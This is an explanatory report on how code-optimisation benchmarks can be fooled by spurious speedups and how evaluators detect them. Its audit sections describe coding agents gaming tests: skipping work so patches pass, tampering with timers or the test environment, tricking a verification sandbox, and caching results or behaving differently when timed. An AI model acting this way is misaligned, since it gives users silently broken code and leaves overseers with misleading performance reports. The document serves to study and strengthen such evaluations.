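A larger input does not always make a program run slower. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, give an example from the contest site Codeforces. Given whole numbers a and b up to 100 and c up to 10,000, the program must decide whether a × x + b × y = c for some non-negative whole numbers x and y. One accepted solution tries values of x and y up to 10,000 and stops when it finds a match.

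If a and b are 100 and c is 10,000, every number is at its maximum, but the program finds x = 0 and y = 100 after about a hundred pairs. It tries more than 12 million pairs before it stops if a and b are 2 and c is 9,999, because two even numbers can't add up to an odd one and so there is no solution.

Yang and colleagues' tool, WEDGE, searches separately for inputs that make each program slow. It runs the program on existing tests and picks two similar inputs, one of which takes far more processor instructions than the other. A language model compares how often each line ran in the two cases and describes the condition that makes the program slow. The model then writes that condition as a check and inserts it into the program.

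Next, a fuzzer, a tool that generates inputs by repeatedly changing earlier ones, runs on the modified program for an hour. It favours inputs that reach new parts of the code, and the inserted checks add such parts, so they steer the search towards slow inputs. A language model writes the rules for changing the inputs so that most keep a valid format. Finally, the tool discards inputs that a validator rejects or on which known correct solutions disagree, and the team keeps the ten slowest remaining inputs for each program.

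The WEDGE evaluation covered 33,020 C++ programs for 154 problems from CodeContests. WEDGE's inputs made the programs run 363 times slower on average than the original tests did, but the median was only 1.65 times, because a minority of programs became much slower. WEDGE found the slowest input for 59% of the programs, compared with at most 15% for any of the three alternatives, which mostly try to make the input as large as possible.

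The team also used the new inputs to re-measure three of Shypula and colleagues' models, all versions of CodeLlama 13B. The programs came from CodeContests, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for PIE's own test set.

| Training of CodeLlama 13B | Mean speedup, original tests | Mean speedup, WEDGE tests | At least 10% faster, original tests | At least 10% faster, WEDGE tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
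| High-quality pairs | 0.93 | 1.18 | 16.6% | 26.6% |
| Performance conditioning | 1.13 | 1.29 | 29.2% | 41.6% |
| All PIE pairs | 1.32 | 1.38 | 56.5% | 60.9% |

Every figure rose, but how much depends heavily on the measure. The last model's mean speedup barely changed when measured by running time, as in the table, but rose from 1.21 to 3.01 when measured by processor instructions.

WEDGE selects inputs for slowness, and a slow input does not necessarily expose a wrong program. Suppose a rewrite of the Codeforces solution lowers both limits from 10,000 to 100. With c at 10,000, it still gives the right answer when a and b are 100, but not when they are 1, because x + y would have to be 10,000 and can be at most 200. On the slow input, where a and b are 2 and c is 9,999, the rewrite correctly prints "no" after about 10,000 pairs instead of more than 12 million. The wrong program would pass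 that test with an apparent speedup of more than 1,000 times. To reject it, an evaluator needs an input whose only solutions have an x or y above 100.

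## What audits of submissions by coding agents found

Since 2025, several teams have audited the code that models submitted, either by having a language model read it or by running a long list of fixed checks. They found many shortcuts, in software libraries as well as GPU kernels. But the teams counted different things, and some of the highest published rates come mainly from faults that save little or no time.

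### GSO's audit of patches to software libraries

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses 102 optimisation tasks from the histories of ten codebases, each based on a change in which a developer made part of the software faster. The agent receives the code from before that change and a performance test, then submits a patch (a set of edits to the code). The patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95% of the developer's speedup.

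In November 2025, Shetty and Jain (2025) published an audit of attempts by the leading models of the time. They used GPT-5 as a judge, giving it the tests, the developer's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric for telling an improvement from an exploit. They asked it several times whether the model's patch was a reward hack and took the majority answer. They checked hundreds of its detections by hand to tune the judge and its rubric.

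On average, the judge labelled 30% of attempts as reward hacking. 18% of all attempts received this label but passed the correctness tests, so the tests caught only about two fifths of the suspected hacks. For o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, the share of all attempts that were labelled as hacks but passed was as high as 30%.

Requiring at least 95% of the developer's speedup removed most of the remaining suspected hacks. Only 1% to 5% of attempts were suspected hacks that met this requirement. But a speed requirement does not test correctness, and the shortcuts that pass it are the ones that save the most time.

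Removing these few suspected hacks dropped o3 from second place to sixth, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth. Each of the 102 tasks is worth about one percentage point, so a few patches can reorder models with similar scores. The GSO leaderboard now includes a column of scores adjusted for detected hacks.

The developers' speedups, which serve as the target, also vary between runs. When Chen and colleagues re-ran them, only 39 of the 102 met GSO's own standard for a valid improvement every time.

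### A check that reads three numbers

One of the suspect patches was for Datasets, a library from the company Hugging Face for handling training data. A user can select rows by giving a list of row numbers. If the numbers are consecutive, the library can take all the rows as one block, which is about 100 times as fast as collecting them one by one. The developer's patch makes sure of this by comparing every number in the list with a counter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a check that reads only three of them. In simplified form:

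```python
def is_consecutive(rows):
    n = len(rows)
    return (rows[-1] == rows[0] + n - 1
            and rows[n // 2] == rows[0] + n // 2)
```

The function wrongly returns true for the list [0, 1, 2, 7, 4]. Because the list has five entries and starts at 0, the function checks that the last entry is 4 and the middle one is 2, and both are. The library then takes five rows starting from row 0. The user asked for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 but gets rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, without any error message.

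GSO's tests used consecutive numbers, reversed sequences and random numbers. Random lists almost never trigger the fault. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rows and a test picks five row numbers at random. Whatever the first number is, the middle and last numbers must each match one particular value to pass the check, so the chance of passing is at most one in a million. Even 1,000 such tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

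Users' lists are often not random, though. If someone takes rows 0 to 9 and swaps rows 1 and 2, the new list also passes the check, and the library silently undoes the swap. The speedup is spurious because the patch saves time by not reading the rest of the list.

### A feature deleted to save time

Another patch was for Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types. Pydantic can create new classes while a program runs, such as a version of a data model that holds whole numbers. Pickling, Python's standard way of saving objects, records the name of an object's class and the module that contains it, so Pydantic registers each new class in the module that requested it. To find that module, the old code examined the whole chain of function calls in progress, which was slow. The developer's solution looks directly at the call that made the request.

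A Gemini model instead deleted the registration, along with the search for the module and a check for name collisions. Creating a class became almost instant, but saving an object of that class failed with an error. The patch passed because no test saved such an object.

A single test of saving would have exposed the fault, since saving fails for every class of this kind, but someone would have had to realise that the patch might break saving. More varied inputs to the tested functions would not have helped. Unlike a contest problem, which states its input contract in a few lines, a library has a contract that includes every feature its users rely on, and its tests may cover only some of those features.

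### Kernels rejected for low precision

In March 2026, Lin, Modi and colleagues presented *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 GPU kernel problems based on 124 AI models. They ran a group of agents on every problem for several rounds. Agents in later rounds could build on any kernel that had passed, so one accepted shortcut could have spread to many others. A language model read every submission, and the test software ran further checks during execution.

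These checks rejected 589 of roughly 4,060 submissions (14.5%). The most common reason, in 259 cases, was computing at lower precision than the problem asked for. For example, a kernel might do its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and convert the result back to 32 bits. This is much faster on recent GPUs, but the usual 16-bit format holds only about three significant digits. It cannot represent 2,049, so a program that counts by adding 1 to a 16-bit total would pass a test with 1,000 items but get stuck at 2,048 in a larger one.

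Lin and colleagues accept low precision when the input and output use the same number format and the result stays within a tight error limit. The same edit can therefore be a legitimate constant-factor speedup on one problem and a spurious one on another, depending on the accuracy the contract requires.

Both this benchmark and GSO also caught agents tampering with timers or the test environment.

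### Sakana AI's correction

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels and improves them over many rounds. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, but the company's technical report gave a median speedup of only 1.52 times for the 186 of 250 tasks that the system sped up.

Outside users then examined the kernels and could not confirm the claimed speedups. By 24 February, Sakana AI had conceded in a statement that its method could "find ways to trick the verification sandbox" (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). The system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

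Zhu and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in KernelBench. It let a kernel copy the correct answer from GPU memory. New input values would not expose such a kernel, because the answer to each one would be in memory too. The evaluator has to fix the test software or read the kernel.

### What the 39.5% figure counts

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) reports an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU kernels an optimisation system had accepted. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites the audit in a discussion of reward hacking, but most of the failures probably have little to do with speed.

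The kernels came from a public collection of 8,920 examples for training models to write GPU code. Shah and Shrestha selected 3,134 kernels for seven kinds of operation, such as matrix multiplication and softmax. The collection has no separate record of correctness, so they treated a kernel as accepted if it had a recorded speedup. They then excluded kernels that their checks did not apply to or that failed to compile on their system, which left 2,638.

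The audit used twelve fixed checks, ten of which applied to these kernels, and no language-model judge. The 39.5% includes only failures that do not depend on how much numerical error a tester allows.

| Failure | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Returns an ordinary number where PyTorch returns an infinity or an invalid number | 868 |
| Gives different outputs on repeated runs | 126 |
| Does not run | 62 |
| Reuses the memory that holds an earlier result | 25 |
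| Causes a GPU error during the checks | 16 |
| At least one of these | 1,043 (39.5%) |

For the check in the top row, Shah and Shrestha placed infinities and invalid numbers in the input and compared where they appeared in the output. An invalid number, written NaN for "not a number", results from calculations such as zero divided by zero. Suppose a ReLU kernel returns x if x > 0 and 0 otherwise. Because NaN > 0 is false, the kernel turns NaN into 0, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

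The difference can matter, because a NaN during training is a sign that something has gone wrong, and this kernel hides it. But writing the kernel this way saves almost no time. Without this check, the failure rate drops from 39.5% to 8.7% (229 kernels).

A few of the remaining failures did make kernels faster. One matrix-multiplication kernel, with a recorded speedup of 4.04, returned every result in the same block of memory. A test that checks each result immediately finds the right numbers, but if a program keeps one result and calls the kernel again, the new result overwrites the old one. Shah and Shrestha attribute the speedup to this reuse of memory, so the speedup is spurious.

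The 39.5% excludes most of the failures that are most similar to a shortened array. On array shapes other than the original, 420 kernels failed, or 18.1% of those the check applied to. Across all checks, including those that depend on an error limit, 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one.

To see how much of this an ordinary test would catch, Shah and Shrestha ran the same kernels through their version of KernelBench's standard check. It accepted 1,487 kernels that their own checks had rejected, and rejected only 14 that their checks had accepted. They traced 31 of the kernels on which the checks disagreed by hand. They judged 16 to be broken and 8 to have real errors that a generous error limit would permit, and set aside the other 7 as out of scope.

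By contrast, 43 of 213 kernels (20.2%) from Sakana AI's public archive failed at least one check other than precision. The company's system had marked all 213 as correct. Thirty-seven failed on a new array shape, which KernelBench-Verified would not count as a fault. Only one gave wrong values when the inputs changed but the shape stayed the same.

### When the auditor writes the contract

In *KernelAudit* (November 2026), Li, Song and colleagues audited six validators that other teams use to accept or reject kernels. They tested the validators on 716 candidate kernels, including some they had built to break the rules. Of the kernels that a validator accepted and the audit could judge, the audit rejected between 51.7% and 66.9%, depending on the validator.

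Few of these failures involved wrong answers. The audit found wrong outputs from 118 candidates, but 313 broke a rule against handing the main computation to an existing library routine. To detect this, the team replaced the routine's result with random noise and checked whether the kernel's output changed. A kernel that calls a library can be correct and do all the required work, so its speedup need not be spurious. Li and colleagues added the rule to the original instructions for the two main collections, which contained no general ban on such calls.

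Two people then reviewed 120 of the candidate kernels without seeing the audit's verdicts. They disagreed on 29, and a third person settled those cases. With the figures adjusted for how the team drew the sample, the audit caught 96% of the kernels that the reviewers considered faulty, but passed only 63% of those they considered clean.

Some of this disagreement was about the rules. The reviewers accepted openly declared library calls. The audit failed one handwritten kernel that spent 99.6% of its GPU time in library routines, but both reviewers passed it because its author had stated that the matrix multiplications were unchanged.

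A strict audit also leaves many tasks without an accepted kernel. In a separate experiment, the team had five candidates for each of 232 tasks. When they chose only candidates that met the audit's criteria, they had a kernel for 62 tasks (27%). Human reviewers found one of these kernels unacceptable and had not reviewed another. When the team chose candidates with the six existing validators instead, they had kernels for 40% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the validator, but the reviewers found 15% to 41% of those kernels unacceptable.

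### How reliable a language-model judge is

Language-model judges have the same difficulty with borderline rules, and they also make clear mistakes. Shetty and Jain checked by hand the patches their judge had flagged as hacks, so they could find legitimate patches flagged by mistake but not hacks the judge had missed.

A majority vote removes only some of the judge's errors. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of five would be wrong about 6% of the time. But if the judge misinterprets what a patch does, it may give the same wrong answer all five times, so a unanimous vote shows only that the judge is consistent.

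Lange and colleagues measured the accuracy of three language-model verifiers that screened kernels before they ran on the GPU. On sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, the verifiers were right 82% of the time about compilation, 80% about memory access and 73% about numerical correctness. Guessing would score 50%. A current model would probably do better than those models, which date from 2025 or earlier, but even a small error rate matters when hacks are rare. If a model legitimately met GSO's speed requirement on 20 of the 102 tasks and the judge wrongly flagged one of those 20 patches, the audit would report a hack rate of about 1%, the lower end of GSO's range.

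Different detectors also miss different exploits. *PerfAgent* (2026) used GPT-5.1 on GSO and on part of SWE-fficiency. SWE-fficiency's own detector missed the most common hack, storing results and reusing them while the benchmark was timing the program. GSO's judge was better at detecting this, but SWE-fficiency's detector could identify programs that behave differently when timed. *PerfAgent* therefore combines the two.

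A rubric also reflects its writers' view of what counts as a fair optimisation. GSO's team calls one of GPT-5's patches a hack. The patch speeds up the exponential function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, for 16-bit numbers. Such a number has only 65,536 possible values, so the patch computes the answer for each of them once and looks it up afterwards. The table covers every 16-bit number, so the gain is real for ordinary calls with such numbers, although the team objected that the patch speeds up only the case that some of the tests use. A stronger objection applies even if lookup tables are fair. The patch replaces NumPy's function with a simpler one that lacks some of the original's features, so programs that use those features would break.

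Calling a patch a hack also suggests that the model meant to cheat, and code alone is weak evidence of that. A programmer in a hurry could write the three-number check in good faith. Li and colleagues state that their labels do not concern intent. A speedup can be spurious whatever the model intended, but intent matters to anyone using these rates as evidence about a model's honesty. In December 2025, GSO released its evaluation logs and transcripts, which could help outsiders judge how an agent arrived at a patch.

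### Why the rates are not comparable

The audits also divide by different totals, so their percentages cannot be ranked against each other.

| Audit | Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shetty and Jain | 30% | Patches the judge labelled as hacks | All attempts |
| Shetty and Jain | 18% | Labelled patches that passed the correctness tests | All attempts |
| Lin and colleagues | 14.5% | Kernels that the judge or run-time checks rejected | All submissions |
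| Shah and Shrestha | 39.5% | Kernels with a failure that no error limit excuses | Kernels with a recorded speedup |
| Li and colleagues | 51.7% to 66.9% | Kernels that broke the audit's contract | Kernels a validator accepted and the audit could decide on |

Calculating a rate over accepted programs instead of all attempts can change it substantially. If half of all attempts on GSO passed the correctness tests, the 18% in the table would be 36% of the accepted patches. None of these rates is the share of accepted speedups that are spurious. To measure that share, an auditor would have to determine whether each accepted program is wrong and whether it is faster because of what it omits.

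The rates may also be out of date. The newest models named in these audits are GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025. KernelBench-Verified tested GPT-5.5 in May 2026, but none of these studies covers a model released since mid-2026. GSO's team expected better models to find subtler exploits, which would make a low rate from the same judge harder to interpret.

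## Checks that separate a shortcut from a better algorithm

Limit tests, comparisons with the reference program and memory checkers can show that a program is wrong. Restoring an old constant, measuring growth and examining the edit help explain where the speed comes from. Programs A to D, constructed solutions for finding the largest prime no greater than n, are convenient for trying all six checks. A is the reference program, B has a shortened table, C fills the table only as far as n, and D uses trial division.

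### Run inputs at every limit

The easiest check is to run the new program at the limits of the input contract, which here are n = 2 and n = 1,000,000. A, C and D pass, and B will probably crash at the larger value. An evaluator doesn't need the right answer to notice a crash, so the check works even if the reference program is too slow to finish.

If the contract limits several quantities, the evaluator also needs to test combinations of their smallest and largest values, because some programs fail only when two quantities are large together. Three quantities have 8 such combinations, and ten have 1,024. The size of some arrays depends on a total or a product, such as the total weight in the parcel problem, so the evaluator also needs an input that makes that total or product as large as possible.

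Testers can find further inputs to try in the rewrite's source code. Any number that sets an array size or loop limit is a possible breaking point, so it makes sense to test values on either side of it. B's table has 10,005 entries, numbered 0 to 10,004. At n = 10,005, B will probably print 10,005, which is divisible by 5, instead of 9,973.

Limit tests rarely reject a genuine optimisation if they stay within the contract. But someone has to find the contract first, and a software library may not have a written one. Large inputs can also take too long to run in a simulator such as gem5. In that case an evaluator can test correctness on an ordinary computer and use the simulator only for timing.

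### Compare outputs across the whole contract

Tests at the limits of the input range miss faults in the middle. To find those faults, an evaluator generates inputs from the whole range the contract allows and compares the outputs of the original and optimised programs.

How to draw the inputs depends on the fault. If every permitted n is equally likely, about 99% of the draws lie beyond B's table, but only about one in 10,000 is 100 or less, so a fault that affects only small numbers would probably go undetected. One remedy is to draw half the values uniformly and the other half so that each number of digits from one to six is equally likely. A third of that second half still lies beyond B's table.

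Testing every permitted value is feasible when the input is a single number. At the assumed timings, running A and D on all 999,999 values takes about 80 minutes. With two numbers of that size, there are about a trillion pairs, and running A alone on all of them would take more than a century.

*A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the slow program to repair faulty rewrites. A language model explains what the slow program does and writes inputs meant to cover edge cases. The slow program runs on those inputs to produce the expected outputs. If the rewrite fails any of these tests, the model receives the error and tries again.

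With DeepSeek-V3, one round of repair using expected outputs from the slow program raised the share of rewrites that passed the benchmark's tests from 61.55% to 74.54%. Running the slow program to get those outputs took only milliseconds. When the model predicted the expected outputs itself, about 16% of them were wrong, and the share rose only to 70.86%.

This method can fail when the model chooses an invalid input. The model works from the slow program, so it may have to guess the largest permitted input from an array size. If it picks n = 1,000,010 for the prime-number problem, A reads past the end of its table and the expected output is meaningless. The method discards inputs in the wrong format, but it would keep this one because the format is correct. A separate program that checks each input against the contract would reject it.

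Differential testing raises more false alarms than limit tests do. A correct rewrite can print a different valid answer or round a number differently. Sometimes the reference program is wrong, as with 0! in the factorial program from PIE. Someone has to look at each disagreement before rejecting the rewrite.

### Run a memory checker on the large inputs

A memory checker can detect a read past the end of an array even if the program prints the right answer. The most popular one for C and C++ is AddressSanitizer, which comes with the GCC and Clang compilers. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *TECH-ASAN*. The tool surrounds each array with "red zones", stretches of memory that the program must not touch. For every eight bytes of memory, it keeps one extra byte recording which of them are usable, and the compiler adds code to check that byte before each read or write.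 The program stops with an error report if it touches a red zone.

These checks roughly double the running time, so the evaluator has to time a separate build without them. Cao and colleagues' version reduces the added time by about a third.

The tool's main limitation is that it checks only what the program does on the input it receives. Song, Lettner and colleagues (2018) describe the results of such tools as "valid for a single run only" in their survey, *SoK*. At n = 5,000, B accesses nothing beyond its table, so the tool reports nothing. At n = 10,007, B probably prints the right answer by luck and passes an ordinary test, but AddressSanitizer would report the out-of-bounds read.

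The checker can also miss an error on a very large input, because the read may land past the red zone. According to Cao and colleagues, the red zone after a global array is about a quarter of the array's size, with a minimum of 32 bytes. B's table therefore has a red zone of about 2,500 bytes, which covers values of n from 10,005 to about 12,500. At n = 1,000,000, the first read lands far beyond it. B would probably crash anyway, but if the program had a second, much larger array right after the table, the read could land there. Song and colleagues note that tools based on red zones can't detect an access that lands in another valid object. It is therefore worth running the checker just past the end of the shortened array as well as at the contract's limit.

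Other tools track the bounds of the array that each pointer belongs to, so they would catch both reads. Song and colleagues report that these tools are slower, raise more false alarms and generally don't work with libraries compiled without them.

An AddressSanitizer report on a permitted input usually points to a real fault, but the fault may predate the optimisation. No optimiser had changed the 99 CodeChef submissions with out-of-bounds accesses. Running the tool on the reference program too shows which reports are new. Memory checkers will not detect a shortcut that stays within its arrays, such as a loop that stops too early or the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged.

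### Put the old constant back

A rewrite often contains several edits, so some of its speedup may be legitimate even if one edit shortened an array. To measure that part, an evaluator can restore the original array size in the new program and time it again. Any remaining speedup over the old program comes from the other edits.

Suppose a reference program takes 12 milliseconds, and the rewrite reads its input faster and cuts its table to a hundredth of the size.

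| Version | Reading input | Filling table | Other work | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 5 ms | 6 ms | 1 ms | 12 ms | 1.0 |
| Rewrite as submitted | 1 ms | 0.06 ms | 1 ms | 2.06 ms | 5.8 |
| Rewrite with the old constant | 1 ms | 6 ms | 1 ms | 8 ms | 1.5 |

The rewrite's faster input gives a genuine speedup of 1.5, and the remaining gain depends on the short table. Shortening only the table in the reference program would give a speedup of 2.0. The product of these two speedups, 3.0, is less than the combined speedup because each edit has a larger relative effect once the other has removed part of the running time. The time savings can be added, with 4 ms from the faster input and 5.94 ms from the table.

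For B, restoring the constant gives back program A and a speedup of 1.0.

The test gives the wrong result if the evaluator restores the array but misses a loop limit hard-coded elsewhere. The program would still skip the work, and the full speedup would look legitimate. Rerunning the limit tests on the restored program guards against this.

Restoring a shortened array to more than the contract requires wrongly penalises a rewrite that only trimmed an oversized array to the contract's limit. The check should therefore restore the array to the smallest size the contract allows, which may be well below the original size. Some of the ten shortened arrays in PIE might keep their speedups under this rule.

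This check requires one more compilation and set of timings per constant, plus the work of identifying the constants that matter. D has no table to restore, but the same idea works for other omissions. For the Datasets patch that reads only three row numbers, an evaluator could put back the full comparison and time the patch again.

### Measure how the work grows

A better algorithm usually changes how fast the running time grows with the input. If the time is proportional to n^b, then doubling n multiplies it by 2^b, so the exponent is

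b = log2(T(2n) / T(n)),

where T(n) is the time for an input of size n. If the time doubles, b is 1. If it quadruples, b is 2, and if it stays the same, b is 0.

A constant-factor gain shifts the whole curve down and leaves b unchanged. A program that always fills a shortened array has a flat curve until the input is too large, and then the program fails. The table below gives the number of crossings-out for A, B and C and the number of divisions for D.

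| Program | Steps, n = 500,000 | Steps, n = 1,000,000 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,120,000 | 2,120,000 | 0 |
| B | undefined | undefined | none |
| C | 1,030,000 | 2,120,000 | 1.04 |
| D | 921 | 1,811 | 0.98 |

A's curve is flat too, so a flat curve alone is not suspicious. Below n = 10,005, B's curve has the same shape as A's with about 1/125 of the steps, as it would with a constant-factor gain. Only B's failure for larger n distinguishes it from such a gain. C and D have higher exponents than A, although neither ever takes more steps than A. The curves therefore matter more than a ranking by exponent.

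D's exponent is also misleading. Trial division takes about √n divisions to confirm a prime, which should give an exponent of 0.5. But on its way down from 1,000,000, D tests 999,997, whose smallest factor is 757, which adds 756 divisions. With the primes 499,979 and 999,983 as inputs, D does 706 and 998 divisions, and the exponent is 0.50. Testing several inputs of each size makes such distortions easier to spot.

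Fixed overhead and noise also distort exponents estimated from running times. At the assumed timings, C takes 2.35 milliseconds at n = 500,000 and 3.75 at n = 1,000,000, which gives an exponent of only 0.67 because both times include a fixed millisecond for starting the program and handling input and output. Subtracting that millisecond brings the exponent to 1.03. A 10% error in one of the two times shifts the exponent by about 0.14 when the sizes differ by a factor of 2, but by only about 0.014 when they differ by a factor of 1,000.

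Goldsmith, Aiken and Wilkerson (2007), in *Empirical Computational Complexity*, avoid timing noise by counting how often each block of code runs. Their tool, trend-prof, runs a program on inputs that span several orders of magnitude and fits a power law to the counts. The fitted law can be inaccurate for larger inputs. A standard sorting function should need a number of comparisons proportional to n log n, which is not a power law, but trend-prof fitted one with an exponent of 1.16. It matched the data up to 64,000 numbers, but for 4 million numbers it predicted 68 million comparisons, and the actual count was 43 million.

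The measure of input size can also be wrong. Selection sort makes about n²/2 comparisons on a list of n items, but the tool gave an exponent of 1.78 instead of 2 when Goldsmith and colleagues used the size of the input file rather than the length of the list. Their larger tests also contained larger numbers, which take more digits to write, so the files grew faster than the lists.

Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025), in *BigO(Bench)*, automate the measurement for Python programs. Their software enlarges the parts of an example input, separately and together, and records time and memory. It then fits a fixed list of growth rates to the results and picks the best fit, favouring simpler ones. Its estimates of time complexity matched a human reviewer's in 84% of a sample of 125, and repeated runs gave the same answer 91.9% of the time. The estimates are useful for comparing thousands of programs,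 but they are too often wrong to be a good reason to reject any single rewrite.

The estimate also depends on which inputs the software tests. Some versions of quicksort take time proportional to n log n on shuffled lists but n² on nearly sorted ones. If the software never generates nearly sorted lists, it underestimates the worst case. Inputs built to make a program slow, like those from WEDGE, could help.

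Chambon and colleagues enlarge inputs up to 3,000 times, well past the contest limits, and tell models to assume that inputs can grow indefinitely. They added this instruction partly because some models had written programs that listed or precomputed answers for the permitted inputs only. This suits a benchmark about growth rates, but it requires programs to handle inputs that the original problem excluded. A and C would also fail on such inputs, because their tables end at entry 1,000,004. An evaluator checking whether a rewrite preserves the behaviour of its reference program has to stay within the original limits.

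Full measurements take a lot of computation, but a version of the method with one measurement per setting used a tenth as much and reproduced 96.6% of the full version's time estimates.

### Check whether the intended edit is there

*Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PatternBench, which checks a rewrite's code as well as its speed. It has 1,244 slow C programs, each with a faster hand-written version and a target edit, such as removing a repeated computation or replacing a data structure. The team kept only programs where the hand-written version stayed faster after the compiler optimised both.

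A model's rewrite first goes through differential testing on nine input configurations. A checker then searches the rewrite's syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure, for the target edit. The rewrite counts as faithful if it passes the tests and the checker finds the edit. A model's faithfulness score is the share of all its attempts that are faithful.

When the prompt named the target edit, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 70% of its rewrites faithful and 90% correct on the tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had nearly as many correct rewrites, at 86%, but only 43% were faithful. The remaining correct programs may contain a different optimisation, no optimisation at all, or the target edit in a form that the checker doesn't recognise.

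Lu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between faithfulness and speedup, based on the averages of 29 models rather than on individual programs. Much of that correlation comes from weak models that score badly on both. Among the ten most faithful models, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about 0.2. In the main text, Lu and colleagues conclude that faithful edits largely drive the speedups, but in the appendix they attribute the differences in speedup more to coding style. Fine-tuning one model raised its faithfulness from 65% to 89% but left its speedup essentially unchanged.

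Lu and colleagues have not yet measured how often the checker is wrong. They call the faithfulness score a lower bound because the checker can miss valid edits, but that holds only if the checker never reports an edit that isn't there and the nine input configurations catch every wrong program. On the related question of whether models had carried out the edits they announced, the checker and a language-model judge agreed only slightly more often than chance, scoring between 0.04 and 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

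Programs A to D show how such a check can go wrong. Suppose the target edit for A is to fill the table only up to n. The check would count C as faithful but not D, although D is the better program at the limit. It would also count a copy of C with a table of only 10,005 entries as faithful if no test used an n above 10,004.

A simpler comparison may be more useful for finding shortcuts. A script can list every changed constant, deleted initialisation and new condition in a rewrite, and a person can then decide which ones need a limit test. Many of these changes will be harmless, so the list should guide further tests and should not be the only reason to reject a program.

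### The six checks on programs A to D

The results for B depend on the memory layout, as before, and the speedups are for n = 5,000.

| Check | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of the contract | Passes | Probably crashes at n = 1,000,000 | Passes | Passes |
| Outputs across the contract | Supplies the answers | Wrong answers or crashes for most n above 10,004 | All match | All match |
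| Memory checker, n = 5,000 | No report | No report | No report | No report |
| Memory checker, n = 10,005 | No report | Reports a read past the table | No report | No report |
| Old constant restored | Not applicable | Speedup falls from 3.7 to 1.0 | Constant unchanged, speedup stays at 3.7 | No table to restore |
| Growth exponent | 0 | 0 up to n = 10,004, then undefined | About 1 | About 0.5 for primes |
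| Structure of the edit | Not applicable | One smaller constant | Loops stop at n | New algorithm |

### Score the results

A rewrite that fails any added test should count as no improvement, even if it passed all the original tests. PIE gives failed rewrites a speedup of 1.0, and Ye and colleagues use the same rule. The rule assumes that the user knows the new program is wrong and keeps the old one. A program with a spurious speedup passes the original tests, so a user who relies on them would not know it is wrong. Evaluations should therefore report the number of such programs alongside the mean speedup.

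Publishing speedups before and after the added tests shows how much the score depended on wrong programs. It also helps to separate that change from a change in the inputs used for timing. For B, C and D, the results would be:

| Tests and timing | B | C | D | Mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests, timed at n = 5,000 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Limit tests added, timed at n = 5,000 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
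| Limit tests added, timed at n = 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The drop from 3.7 to 2.8 comes from a spurious speedup. The further drop to 1.9 comes from C, which is correct but no faster than A at the limit. Someone who saw only the first and last figures might attribute the whole drop to wrong programs.

Under best-of-k, the score also depends on whether the added tests run before or after the evaluator picks the fastest rewrite. If they run before, a correct but slower sample can replace the shortcut. If they run after, a shortcut that fails them gives the model a speedup of 1.0 for that problem. Either rule is defensible, but scores under the two rules are not comparable.

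These figures mean little unless the timings are repeated. *SWE-Opt*, which uses 102 optimisation tasks from three Python libraries, starts each program in several fresh, isolated environments and lets it warm up before timing it. It repeats the measurements until the 90% confidence interval is no wider than a tenth of the mean, or until it reaches a fixed limit. It counts a change in running time only if the change is at least twice as large as the widest such interval, within or between environments, for either version. If that interval is 4% of the mean, the running time has to change by at least 8%.

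This filter removed most of the apparent results. Three models working as agents wrote patches that passed the correctness tests on 84% to 94% of tasks, but the patches measurably changed the running time on only 15% to 18%. The developers' own patches measurably improved the running time on 93% of tasks.

*SWE-Opt* also times each patch on up to 24 combinations of inputs and settings. For one patch that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the xarray library, the speedup grew with input size and reached about 100× on the largest input. For this patch, the speedup at each input size would be more informative than a single mean.

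The noise filter also rejects some real gains, such as a gain of 5% when the noise is 4%. More repetitions can narrow the interval enough to recover some of them.

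## Proving that the faster program does the same thing

An evaluator can test every permitted input only when there are few of them, as with the single number in the prime problem. A proof of equivalence covers every input, so it rules out shortcuts that fail only on untested inputs. Writing such proofs by hand takes so much work that engineers have mostly reserved them for critical software such as cryptography. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (October 2026), Ye and colleagues had coding agents write a faster program and its proof together.

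### The old program as the specification

The agents worked in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems about programs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. If f is the reference program, f′ the rewrite and t(f′) the rewrite's running time on a fixed workload, the task is to

minimise t(f′), subject to a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for all x.

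Program B, with its shortened prime table, can't meet this condition. For n = 1,000,000, the reference program A prints 999,983, but B has no defined result.

Most other work on verified code checks whether a program meets a formal specification. Someone has to write that specification, and they can easily leave something out. Suppose the specification for the prime problem required only that the output be a prime no greater than n. A program that always prints 2 would satisfy it and run very fast. Requiring the same output as the old program rules this out, and nobody has to write a separate specification.

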